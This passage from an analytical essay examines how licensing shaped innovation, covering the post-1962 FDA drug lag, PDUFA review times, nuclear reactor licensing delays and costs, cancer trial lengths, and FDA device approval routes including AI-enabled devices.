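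British research productivity fell by almost two-thirds without an efficacy rule, so something else must have been making new drugs harder to find. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's claim that the American law explains everything, but the law probably had a large effect as well. The last row of the table supports this, because British productivity fell by more than half around the time Britain introduced its own efficacy rule, while American productivity fell by only about a quarter.

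The comparison uses only two years of British data from before 1962, so an unusually good or bad 1960 or 1961 in either country would make the estimate wrong. Britain also started safety reviews in 1963, which would make the estimate too low.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the dates on which drugs reached different countries. Unlike a count of missing drugs, this method distinguishes drugs that arrived late from those that never arrived. His *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) covered nine areas of medicine from January 1962 to March 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first.

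The United States approved some drugs only after dozens of other countries had. It was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole. It was the 39th country where patients could get the antibiotic cephalexin, even though an American company had developed it. The FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain.

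Wardell was campaigning for reform and chose examples that supported it. Davis and Abraham (2013), in *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, regard the drug lag as largely a myth. They cite a review of 198 drugs available abroad at the end of 1976, which found that only 14% offered a potential advance in treatment. They also cite a study of 34 drugs that panels of doctors and pharmacists considered very important. Among eight rich countries between 1970 and 1988, the United States ranked third in approving these drugs, and it approved more of them before Britain did than after.

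These findings weaken Wardell's case but don't refute it. Fourteen per cent of 198 is still about 28 potentially useful drugs. The ranking covers years when the FDA had already begun to catch up in some fields, and Wardell himself wrote in 1979 that new managers had cleared the backlog of blood pressure drugs.

Companies caused some of the delay. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined 27 applications that had waited more than three years for an FDA decision. Davis and Abraham report that the applications were incomplete and that the companies confirmed this.

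### Nine years without beta-blockers

Beta-blockers are the most famous example of the drug lag. According to Henninger, who wrote many of the Wall Street Journal's editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, Europeans could get them from 1967 to reduce the risks that follow a heart attack. Americans had to wait until 1976. The FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours and ordered long-term animal studies. Critics argued that the delay did more harm than good, because the drugs could save at least 10,000 lives a year.

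The nine-year gap is much better established than the number of deaths. Attributing 90,000 deaths to the FDA assumes that practolol, a beta-blocker, would have saved 10,000 lives in each of the nine years. Wardell's 1979 article gives the figure of 10,000 for that drug alone, and only if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. Doctors rarely use a new drug optimally from its first day on sale, and in 1967 they would also have needed good evidence that it prevented deaths in these patients. Practolol had known toxic effects, although Wardell considered them small and controllable.

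Wardell's estimate for another drug, nitrazepam, is even harder to use because the length of the delay is in doubt. Henninger cites his claim that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives because nitrazepam did not reach the United States until 1971, five years after Britain. Yet in 1979 Wardell still complained that Americans lacked the drug, at least as a treatment for epilepsy.

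Control over trials can also delay the discovery that an old drug has a new use. According to Wardell, the drug company Squibb wanted to test in 1969 whether aspirin prevented deaths among heart attack survivors, but an FDA reviewer kept asking for more data and animal studies until Squibb gave up. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million study of the same question. This is only Wardell's side of the story, but if it is right, the public waited an extra five years to learn whether a drug most households already had could prevent these deaths.

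### Fees, deadlines and faster reviews

FDA reviews became much slower after 1962. The figures below measure the time from application to approval. They are not strictly comparable, because the earlier ones are averages and the later ones are medians, and Grabowski and colleagues describe their data as crude.

| Year | Time from application to approval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 7 months | Grabowski and colleagues |
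| After 1967 | 27 months | Grabowski and colleagues |
| 1979 | 34 months | Wardell |
| 1993 | 14.9 months (priority), 27.2 months (standard) | Danzon and Keuffel |
| 2003 | 6.7 months (priority), 23.1 months (standard) | Danzon and Keuffel |

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, known as PDUFA, was meant to shorten these times. Companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA aimed to review priority drugs, which address an unmet medical need, within six months and standard drugs within ten. By 2010 the fees came to $573 million a year and covered 62% of the cost of processing applications. In 2013 the fee for an application with new clinical data was almost $2 million.

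PDUFA is a useful natural experiment because it added reviewers and set deadlines but left the basic requirement for evidence in place. If reviews became faster, a staff shortage had probably caused much of the earlier delay. Between 1993 and 2003, the median time to approval fell by about eight months for priority drugs and four months for standard drugs. Approval of standard drugs still took far longer than the ten-month deadline, partly because the FDA can meet the deadline by turning an application down. The company then has to answer the objections and wait again.

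This experiment has no control group, because every new drug came under the new system. The FDA was also already under pressure to move faster, with AIDS activists demonstrating outside its headquarters in 1988, and European agencies were speeding up too. Davis and Abraham report that in Britain, applications rose by 87% in the ten years to 1986 while the number of staff grew by only 9%. Britain then created an agency funded entirely by company fees, and its processing time for new drugs fell from 154 working days in 1989 to 67 in 1993. This makes it more likely that money and staff explain a good part of the American improvement.

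Deadlines could lead officials to approve drugs too hastily. In Carpenter's earlier model, an unsure official can keep waiting for more data, but a deadline makes that harder. Carpenter and co-authors have since studied approvals that bunched just before the PDUFA deadlines. Careful people also tend to finish work close to its due date, so bunching alone does not prove that officials were hasty. A more useful test is whether drugs approved at the last minute cause more safety problems than others.

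### Did faster approval make drugs less safe?

The economist Mary Olson studied reports of side effects to see whether PDUFA had made drugs less safe. Her 2004 study, as described by Danzon and Keuffel, compared priority drugs with others and adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed them, which diseases they treated and what kinds of patients took them. She concluded that PDUFA had increased reports of serious reactions by 60–84% and reports of fatal reactions by 61–83%.

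Olson compared this harm with the benefit of getting priority drugs sooner. Under assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the harm, the harm reduced the gain in years of life by only 8%. The figure rose to 11% when Olson assumed that doctors had failed to report 30% of the reactions. A large percentage rise in a small number of deaths can still be small compared with the number of lives that a drug prolongs.

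In a cost-benefit study, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and co-authors (2008) weighed the benefits of faster access to drugs against the possible harm from drugs that companies later withdrew. Danzon and Keuffel report that the harm looked fairly small next to the benefits, even on conservative assumptions.

Both conclusions depend heavily on how much good the faster drugs did. Olson took her figure from research by Frank Lichtenberg, who found that people with a disease lived longer as more priority drugs for it became available. Those patients may also have gained from better surgery or earlier diagnosis, in which case the estimate overstates the drugs' benefit. The harm is uncertain too, because doctors report only some of the side effects they see, and nobody knows what share. The General Accounting Office found no significant difference in the rate of withdrawals before and after PDUFA,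 but it did not adjust for other changes.

A country that stops lagging behind others in approving drugs also loses some information about their safety. When American approvals came years after European ones, the FDA could see what had happened to European patients, as it did with thalidomide. Once Americans are among the first to take a drug, they are also among the first to suffer any side effects that the trials missed.

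### The United States, Europe and Japan

The drug lag lasted well into the 1980s. Henninger cites a study by the Center for the Study of Drug Development at Tufts University of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986. About 72% of them had already been available abroad, for an average of 5.5 years. Davis and Abraham point out that the drug industry helped fund the Tufts centre. The comparison may also be a little unfair, since almost any country will look slow next to whichever foreign country approved a drug first.

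The United States' position relative to Europe has changed since the 1990s. Danzon and Keuffel, using evidence up to about 2010, conclude that the United States no longer trailed the major European markets and may have been ahead of them in both the number and timing of important new drugs. American, European and Japanese regulators had agreed on many requirements, so a company could use much of the same evidence in all three places.

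The remaining gap with Europe had more to do with prices than with licensing. Many European governments limit what companies can charge, and some base their limits on prices in other countries. A company that launches early in a low-price country may therefore have to accept a lower price elsewhere, so companies sometimes delay launches there. Comparing launch dates today would make European regulators look slower than they are. Licensing still mattered in Japan, where the government required some trials on Japanese patients. Drugs arrived unusually late there, even though prices for new drugs were relatively high.

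### How long was the delay?

In the 1970s and 1980s, the American system probably delayed a typical new drug by two to four years. The lower figure comes from review times, which grew by roughly two years after 1962. The higher figure comes from the Tufts study, where the average lag was about four years if 72% of the drugs were 5.5 years late and the rest were not late at all. Some drugs, such as beta-blockers, were delayed much longer. Companies caused part of the four-year lag by applying late or sending incomplete applications, so the delay caused by the regulator was probably closer to two years. The most valuable drugs may also have been delayed less than average, since David Dranove and David Meltzer found that important drugs had moved through development and approval faster than others since the 1950s.

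From the 1990s, the lag behind Europe was close to zero, and the review took between about six months and two years. These figures exclude any extra time companies spend on trials because they need a licence. Drugs took about 90 months to go from first human test to approval in the 1990s, compared with 99 months in the 1980s. There is no good estimate of how much of that time companies would have spent on trials if they hadn't needed a licence. The FDA's fast-track programme, which gives companies more advice during their trials, reduced total development time by about two and a half years. That is far more than PDUFA saved on reviews, although the programme covers only drugs for serious conditions, which may be quicker to test.

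The 1962 law could have had a bigger effect by deterring new drugs than by delaying them. If it had delayed every drug by two years but stopped none, about 80 would have dropped out of Peltzman's eight-year period, but he found 200 missing. Unless his forecast was too high, the other 120 must have been delayed much longer or never arrived. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which implies that the same research budget would produce 44–57% fewer drugs.

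Delay can also deter companies from developing drugs, because a patent keeps running while a company waits for approval. Wardell reports that the average new drug approved in 1966 had 13.8 years of patent protection left, while one approved in 1977 had 8.9. That gave companies about five fewer years to recover their costs before competitors could copy the drug. Congress responded in 1984 by letting companies extend a drug's patent by up to five years to make up for some of the time spent on trials and review.

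The estimates of deterrence, however, are much less certain than those of delay. They rest on a forecast from fifteen years of data and a comparison with two years of British data. Costs also kept rising long after the new law took effect. The average cost of developing a drug rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s, although Danzon and Keuffel found no major change in the formal requirements during that time. They suggest that companies had moved to more difficult diseases and that long-term illnesses needed longer trials. If those changes had already begun in the 1960s, some of the drugs that Peltzman counted as missing would not have appeared under the old law either.

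## How much of nuclear power's slowdown came from licensing?

The number of medicines lost after 1962 can only be estimated, but the reactors that Americans never built are on record because utilities ordered them and then cancelled the orders. Working out how much licensing contributed to the cancellations is harder, because electricity demand, interest rates and safety rules all changed within a few years of each other.

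### Orders, costs and construction times

In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity. According to Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, this was the first reactor that a utility bought on its economic merits alone. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse stopped selling complete plants at fixed prices in 1966, having lost a lot of money on them. Utilities kept ordering reactors anyway, even though they now had to bear any cost overruns themselves:

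| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Net orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 1968–71 | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| 1972–74 | 108 | 21 | 87 |
| 1975–76 | 7 | 16 | −9 |

Reactor costs were rising quickly by then. Montgomery and Quirk find that the cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose by 136% between 1972 and 1976, to $560, while construction prices in general rose by 49%. They exclude fixed-price plants, whose reported costs were too low. If nuclear costs had followed construction prices and interest rates, they would have risen by about 60%.

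Reactors also took longer to build. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that the time from planning to completion had grown from 6–7 years to 10–11 in about a decade. The review for a construction permit took one to two years in the 1960s and about three in the 1970s. Construction took about five years for reactors finished in the early 1970s, and utilities expected it to take seven and a half for the next reactors due. The longer permit review therefore accounts for roughly one and a half of the four extra years.

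Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay cost $8.9 million before the construction permit and $10.6 million after it, for a large reactor costing a little over $1.2 billion. About $6.1 million of the first figure is inflation, because labour and materials would cost the utility more later. Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, objects that a utility can invest the money it hasn't yet spent, which should roughly offset the higher prices. Without inflation, a month of delay before the permit costs about $2.8 million, most of it to replace the electricity the reactor would have produced.

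Reactor construction was still slow and expensive after the 1970s. The two newest reactors at Vogtle received their combined licence in 2012, about four years after the application. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, roughly seven years late. The project was originally estimated at about $14 billion and cost more than $30 billion. Nearly all of the overrun came after the owners had permission to build and run the reactors.

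### The case against the regulators

People who blame regulation for the slowdown often start with the 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to write its own environmental reports instead of relying on those from utilities and other agencies. The AEC then had to review plants that were already running or half built, as well as new applications. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, finds that construction permits issued before the ruling took an average of 14 months. Those under review at the time averaged 40 months, and later ones averaged 33. But reviews had already been getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't explain the whole increase.

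The safety rules were changing too. In 1970 the AEC began publishing regulatory guides, which told companies how to satisfy its requirements. Benson counts 36 new guides on the design or construction of power plants in 1973, and 30 revisions in 1978. Some of the new guides only explained old rules, so the count exaggerates how much the requirements changed. Even so, utilities had to keep up with the changes while still designing their plants. According to Ehrlich, only 30–35% of a reactor's design was complete when officials reviewed it for a construction permit.

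Cohen counts only two major backfits by 1978. The first required emergency cooling systems, and the owner of the Indian Point 1 reactor shut it down rather than pay for one. The second followed a fire at the Browns Ferry plant and cost about $1 million per reactor. Changes on paper were far more common, since the design of every reactor that went through a permit review up to 1978 had to be changed.

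Montgomery and Quirk conclude that costs rose before 1970 mainly because of shortages and bottlenecks in licensing, construction and equipment supply. They attribute most of the increase after 1970 to changes that opponents won in the licensing system, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. An AEC study they cite estimated that environmental and safety changes ordered between 1971 and 1973 added $90 million to the cost of a typical large plant. Montgomery and Quirk judged the relative importance of these causes from the industry's history because they thought there were too few plants, with too many differences between sites, for a reliable statistical test.

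Irvin Bupp found that reactors with longer permit reviews cost more in total, while construction time on site made no significant difference to the total. He suggested that a long review was a sign of stricter demands on the design. If he was right, the wait itself may not have caused much of the extra cost.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while it dealt with the emergency and reconsidered its rules. It then required better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, including at plants still under construction. This was expensive for utilities with half-finished reactors, particularly because interest rates were very high in the early 1980s. But the accident can't have caused the collapse in orders, which had happened four years earlier.

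Ted Nordhaus, who co-founded the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, has argued that the NRC considers the risks of reactors but not the harm from the fossil fuels people burn instead. If so, the NRC may well have set its requirements too high. But the argument doesn't show how much those requirements contributed to the slowdown.

### The case that demand and management were to blame

Ehrlich examined 84 reactors that were under construction in August 1977. On average, each was already 26 months behind the completion date that its owner had announced. He assigned the delays to these causes, using NRC records and calls to the utilities and the NRC:

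| Cause of delay during construction | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 27% |
| Difficulty raising money | 19% |
| Government, courts and referendums | 19% |
| Problems managing the project | 18% |
| Labour problems and late or faulty materials | 8% |
| Unknown | 9% |

The NRC was responsible for no more than 173 of the 2,189 months of delay, or about two months per reactor. Courts and voters caused much of the rest of the government's share. A state referendum delayed one reactor by 46 months. The largest cause of delay was the slowdown in demand after the 1973 oil shock. The owner of the four planned Harris reactors in North Carolina postponed them by an average of 54 months because it no longer expected to need the power so soon.

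These figures probably understate the effect of regulation, because Ehrlich measured delay against each utility's own schedule. If a utility scheduled two extra years for construction because it expected new rules, those years would not count as a delay. One cause of delay can also hide another. A utility that had run out of money might not have minded a slow safety review, and officials might not have hurried if they knew the utility was in court.

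Regulation could also have caused some of the financial trouble by making investors afraid to lend to utilities that were building reactors. Ehrlich found little sign of this. New York's utility regulator had studied the prices of utilities' securities and found that they didn't depend on whether a company used coal or nuclear fuel. And most of the financing delays came in late 1974 and early 1975, when utilities in general were struggling to borrow.

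The timing of orders also counts against regulation as the main cause. Utilities ordered 108 reactors in 1972–74, when a construction permit took about three years on average to obtain and the Calvert Cliffs ruling had already changed the rules. They almost stopped ordering in 1975, after growth in electricity demand had slowed. The trade magazine Electrical World, cited by Montgomery and Quirk, estimated that utilities had delayed 36% of the reactors under construction in 1974, mostly by choice. Regulation could still have reduced orders after a lag, because utilities kept underestimating reactor costs and may have needed several years to see the full effect of the new rules.

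### Why construction permits took so long

Many in the industry believed that opponents were using hearings to obstruct reactors. Cohen tested this with a sample of 116 reactors whose owners had applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. She recorded which objections opponents raised, how the licensing boards ruled on them and how long each case took.

Licensing boards rejected, set aside or passed on 87 of the 103 objections that opponents raised about safety and the environment, and fully accepted only four major ones. Compared with other cases filed in the same year, cases with an objection about accidents took about 11 months longer, those involving quality control or evacuation plans took 7 months longer, and those about the environmental review took 6 months longer. Cases with complaints about procedure, such as claims that the board was biased, were not clearly longer.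 If obstruction had been the main problem, cases with these procedural complaints should have had the longest delays.

In Cohen's model, an application from 1966 with no objections took about 15 months, and one from 1970 took about 29. An objection about accidents would raise the 1970 figure to 40 months. The boards ruled that all 18 accident objections were outside the scope of their cases because they concerned rules that applied to all reactors. Officials seem to have spent the extra time on these questions anyway, and Cohen concludes that the NRC's own uncertainty about safety was the main reason for delay.

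The objection may not have caused the 11-month difference. Opponents may have been more likely to bring up accidents when a plant had a difficult site or an unusual design, and that plant would have taken longer to review anyway. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 18 months. Montgomery and Quirk show that uncontested cases also took longer over time, averaging 9 months for 1966 applications and 28 months for 1970 applications. Contested cases rose from 14 months to 41. Most of the increase would therefore probably have happened even if nobody had objected, although these averages come from only a few reactors each year.

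Some of the delay was administrative and had nothing to do with safety. Nobody contested the Forked River reactor in New Jersey, yet its permit took 37 months, largely because the AEC needed 26 months to assemble a licensing board. In Tennessee, the uncontested Hartsville application took 32 months. Cohen cites a government audit that found about seven of those months unnecessary. NRC staff took 57 days to decide whether the application was complete, though their own rules allowed about 30, and another 33 days to publish a short notice.

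Ehrlich's study of 24 later projects broadly supports Cohen. The average permit came ten months after the NRC's target date. Questions about safety and the environment caused about six months of delay and public participation about six, with some overlap.

### France and South Korea

Having a licensing system was not enough to make reactor construction costs rise as steeply as they did in the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It reports that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in France and fell in South Korea, although all three countries licensed their reactors.

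Lovering and colleagues used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and so incurred no interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that this measure hides much of the real cost of nuclear power and that the study gave misleading weight to early demonstration reactors. Lovering and colleagues replied that overnight cost is the right measure for comparing countries, because interest rates differ so much between places and periods.

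Both sides have a point, but the critics' objection matters more for judging the effect of delay. When a half-built plant stands idle, much of the utility's loss is interest, which overnight cost excludes. The comparison is therefore better evidence about design changes and poor construction than about delay.

France and South Korea also differed from the United States in ways that had little to do with safety rules. In each country a single dominant utility ordered series of similar reactors, with strong government support. In the United States dozens of utilities ordered reactors from four manufacturers and hired different firms to design the rest of the plant. Standardisation can make both construction and reviews easier. Ehrlich reports that when several American utilities applied with one shared design, the NRC's safety review took 2.5 staff-years per application instead of 10. The utilities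 may not have saved time, however, since Cohen found that permits for these plants seemed to take as long as any others.

Ehrlich also estimated that licensing would take one year, about 18 months less, if the United States copied European procedures, with one licence, standard designs and no public participation. Even then, an American reactor would have taken around nine years from planning to completion, so faster licensing alone could not have restored the lead times of the 1960s.

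*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations caused only part of the increase. In recent projects, workers got far less done per hour than the industry had expected.

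Some of the soft costs come from regulation rather than bad management. If a new rule forces engineers to redraw a pipe, the builders may have to stop, take out finished work and wait for an inspector, which would appear in the accounts as extra supervision and low productivity. But Vogtle's owners had a certified design and a combined licence before they began the main construction work, and their costs still more than doubled. Poor construction can cause a large overrun even without the upheaval in the rules that utilities faced in the 1970s.

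### What did the longer reviews buy?

Some reviews led to obvious improvements. The owner of the Hope Creek reactor in New Jersey moved it to a new site after a review found that too many people lived near the first one. The whole process took 57 months. At Diablo Canyon in California, officials learned of a geological fault two miles away only after issuing the construction permits, and a nearly finished reactor then stood idle while they studied the earthquake risk. Ehrlich thought an earlier review of the site might have avoided the delay.

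Benson looked for a more general effect on safety. American reactor owners must report events such as unplanned shutdowns and safety system failures. He compared these reports for 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020 with the time each reactor had taken to get its operating licence. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports. The average review lasted 21 months for licences issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications made after it, an increase associated with about 42% fewer reports.

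For a single reactor, a small delay has a tiny effect. If a review takes 50 months, making it 1% longer adds about two weeks. A typical reactor in the mid-1980s filed about 60 reports a year, so a 0.4% drop is roughly one fewer report every four years. On Ehrlich's estimate, the extra two weeks would have cost about $5 million if they delayed the reactor's opening.

Benson says he has not shown that longer reviews caused the improvement. One difficulty is that the operating licence review ran alongside construction and officials timed it to finish when the plant did, so a long review may just mean slow construction. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the reviews took extraordinarily long because the owner had suspended construction. Benson adjusted for construction time and cost and got the same result, but construction time and review time are too closely connected for this adjustment to separate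 them fully.

Differences between utilities could also explain the result. Benson in effect compares reactors that began operating at about the same time, so those with the longest reviews are those whose owners applied earliest. A well-organised company might both apply early and run its reactor carefully, which would exaggerate the benefit of scrutiny. The bias could also go the other way, because a badly built plant could have both a long review and many later problems.

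Benson found no link between a reactor's safety and the length of its construction permit review, the number of documents filed by state governments, or the number of times the company had to amend its safety report. If scrutiny in general made reactors safer, at least some of these should have shown an effect. He suggests that permit reviews led to rules that applied to every reactor, so the benefits would not appear in a comparison between reactors. That is plausible, but it means his method can't detect what may have been the main benefit of the reviews.

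His figures also show that reactors improved after they were licensed, with the typical reactor filing 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Operators' experience and continuing oversight could both have contributed. The reports mostly concern minor events, so neither this decline nor the 0.4% figure is a good measure of the risk of a meltdown. Longer reviews may have made reactors somewhat safer, but the evidence is too weak to put a value on the delay.

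### Waiting and changing requirements

Waiting for a construction permit added about 18 months to a reactor's lead time, somewhat over a third of the total increase. By Ehrlich's figures, an 18-month delay cost about $50 million without inflation and $160 million with it, or 4% and 13% of the price of a large reactor. The wait explains only a small part of the 136% rise in costs over four years.

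Changing requirements probably cost much more. The AEC attributed $90 million of a typical plant's cost to its new rules, or $90 per kilowatt. The average cost of a finished reactor rose by about $320 per kilowatt between 1972 and 1976, so the new rules would account for a little over a quarter of the increase. This comparison is rough, because the AEC's estimate was for plants ordered in 1973, which were finished later. General inflation and higher interest rates explain just under half of the rise. New requirements could account for at most the remaining half or so, and probably less, because skilled workers and parts were also in short supply. A reasonable estimate of their share is between a quarter and a half.

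The effect on orders is harder to measure, because delay and falling demand made each other worse. A utility that needs ten or twelve years to finish a reactor has to predict demand for electricity that far ahead. Cohen describes a hearing at which opponents argued that New York State would not need the power from a second reactor at Nine Mile Point. The board approved the reactor anyway, and shortly afterwards the utility postponed it by a year because demand had fallen. If reactors had still taken six years, utilities could have waited longer before committing, and might have cancelled fewer. Licensing added to costs and lead times, which left the industry less able to survive the fall in demand, but it was probably not the main reason that orders collapsed in 1975.

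## Have licences changed the order in which technologies arrive?

Licensing reverses the order in which two technologies arrive only if it delays the earlier invention more than the later one, by longer than the time between them. Delays to reactors and medicines are therefore not enough to show that other technologies overtook them. Regulators have rarely set out to change the order. Where American rules did change it, they mostly did so by accident, because some products were quicker to test or fitted an existing category.

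### Cancers that are quick to test

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer when they take it. This is fairly quick if most patients would otherwise die within a year, and very slow if most would live for ten. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials that reported results in 2011. One tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 13 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed the men for a median of nine years and took 18 years in all. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the long one.

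To see whether this was typical, the economists sorted American cancer patients by the organ affected and how far the disease had spread, which gave 201 groups. They then counted the trials between 1973 and 2011 that each group could join. The totals by stage were roughly as follows:

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant organs | 10% | 12,000 |
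| Spread nearby | 50% | 10,000 |
| Not spread | 70% | 6,000 |

Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients hardly changed this result.

Early cancers might attract less research because they offer scientists fewer opportunities, or because patients with advanced cancer are willing to pay more. Leukaemias and lymphomas help to test these explanations, because the FDA has long accepted changes in the blood and bone marrow as surrogate endpoints for them, in place of survival. If long trials put companies off, slow-moving blood cancers should attract more research than other slow-moving cancers, while fast-killing blood cancers should attract about as much as other fast-killing cancers. Budish and colleagues found both patterns. Blood cancers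 had 112% more trials overall than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose, as it did for other cancers. The fast-killing blood cancers did not have extra trials, which they should have had if blood cancers were just easier to treat.

Data on funding support the same conclusion. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years, essentially all were publicly funded. An American patent lasts 20 years, so a company that needed longer would have no protection left by the time it could sell anything. The funder is unknown for about half of the trials, which makes these figures less reliable than the overall pattern.

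If companies had not needed to prove longer survival, treatments for early cancers would probably have arrived sooner relative to those for advanced cancers. Particular drugs that were delayed or never developed are much harder to name, because nobody keeps a list of drugs that companies chose not to develop. Licensing is also only part of the cause, since patents and impatient managers contribute, and the study can't separate their effects. Even without a licensing requirement, a company might run a long trial to persuade doctors and insurers.

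Budish and colleagues estimate that if research on other cancers had been as quick as research on blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, or roughly a year each. They value this at $89 billion, with a margin of error from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate assumes that every cancer has an early measurement as dependable as a blood count, but many do not. Doctors can measure the protein PSA in men with prostate cancer, for example, but the researchers note that nobody knew whether a treatment that lowered it would help men live longer.

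Heart disease had better measurements. The Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades with federal funding, found that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol were critical risk factors. Later trials helped confirm this, and companies could then win approval for most heart drugs by showing that they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting to count deaths. Several drugs that help prevent heart disease reached the market this way, whereas the FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer when Budish and colleagues wrote. Biology may explain some of that contrast, but public research that validates a quick test can clearly bring a whole class of drugs to market sooner.

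### The penalty for being first

The first product of its kind can take longer to approve even when its trials are short. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied high-risk medical devices that the FDA approved between 1977 and 2007. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the second. In the published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she estimates that such a delay costs upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

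The extra months had little to do with officials needing time to understand an unfamiliar technology. After allowing for new product codes, the labels the FDA uses to group similar devices, Stern found that whether the technology itself was new explained nothing further about the delay. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984, and from 1997 it gave some redesigned models new codes. The first model under a new code still took longer to approve, even though officials already knew how defibrillators worked.

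She suspects that the time is spent working out what an application should contain and how to judge it. The FDA eventually published its criteria for nine kinds of device, and approval times for later devices fell by about 40%, or six months. Officials had also gained experience by then, so the published criteria may explain only part of the drop.

Medicines show a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Stern cites research in which the second drug for a disease took just over a week longer to win approval than the first. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, offer an explanation based on 766 drugs submitted from 1979 onwards. Patients campaign hardest when they have no treatment, and the pressure eases once one exists, as it did after the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987. Every drug company also knows roughly what a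 drug application should contain, whereas the evidence for a device may come from many kinds of study. But the FDA was quicker with companies that had often applied before, and this familiarity accounted for 30–55% of large companies' advantage over small ones.

A seven-month penalty will seldom let a second device overtake the first, because the second benefits from questions the first has already settled. It is more likely to affect which devices companies develop. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower for pioneers than for followers, depending on the definition. Some constrained firms may have waited for a richer rival to go first, and others may have kept to improving devices in existing categories. Small firms might also avoid new categories for other reasons, such as the cost of finding customers.

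### Devices that resemble older devices

Most devices that need a review avoid the full approval process that Stern studied and instead use a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, officials compare the products' intended use, technology and performance test results. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms that put the average cost of this route at $24 million, against $75 million for full approval. The FDA initially places markedly new devices in the strictest class, although since 1997 their makers have been able to ask for a lower one. If two equally risky devices were invented on the same day, the one that resembled an older product would normally reach the market first.

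By the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 medical devices that use AI (96%) had come through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, finds that the annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, while the total for all devices barely changed. He argues that the 510(k) comparison, which was designed for physical objects, makes little sense for a statistical model that has learned from data. Two programs that look for lung tumours on scans may have the same purpose and similar test scores, yet miss tumours in different kinds of patient.

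The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images, although in March 2026 it gave one such product a designation meant to speed up its development and review. Image-reading programs have therefore arrived first, but developers also invented them first, so these programs would probably have arrived first without any licensing.

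Better evidence comes from cases where the FDA changed the rules for existing types of device. Rogers compared types that the FDA moved from the strictest class to the middle one with similar types that it did not move. Patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315% for the reclassified types. They did not change for closely related types, so the lighter rules seem to have produced extra inventions rather than drawing effort away from those types.

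The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to a less strict class, which it did in 1994, and improved lenses followed. Those improvements would probably have come sooner under the lighter rules, and might have arrived before advances in devices that were already under them. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries and other adverse events after device types were reclassified this way, so the stricter class had apparently held back many devices without making patients much safer. But all of these devices were well understood, and the same change could be more dangerous for a radically new one.

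### Did licensing choose the light-water reactor?

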